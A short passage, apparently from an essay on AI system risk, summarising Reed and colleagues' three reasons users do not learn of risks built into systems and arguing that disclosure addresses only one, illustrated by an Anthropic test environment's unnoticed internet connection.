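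Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users don't know about the risks that others have built into their systems: suppliers may withhold what they know, they may be unaware that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. Disclosure can remove only the first reason. In Anthropic's tests, neither company knew about the environment's internet connection, so full disclosure by both would not have revealed it.
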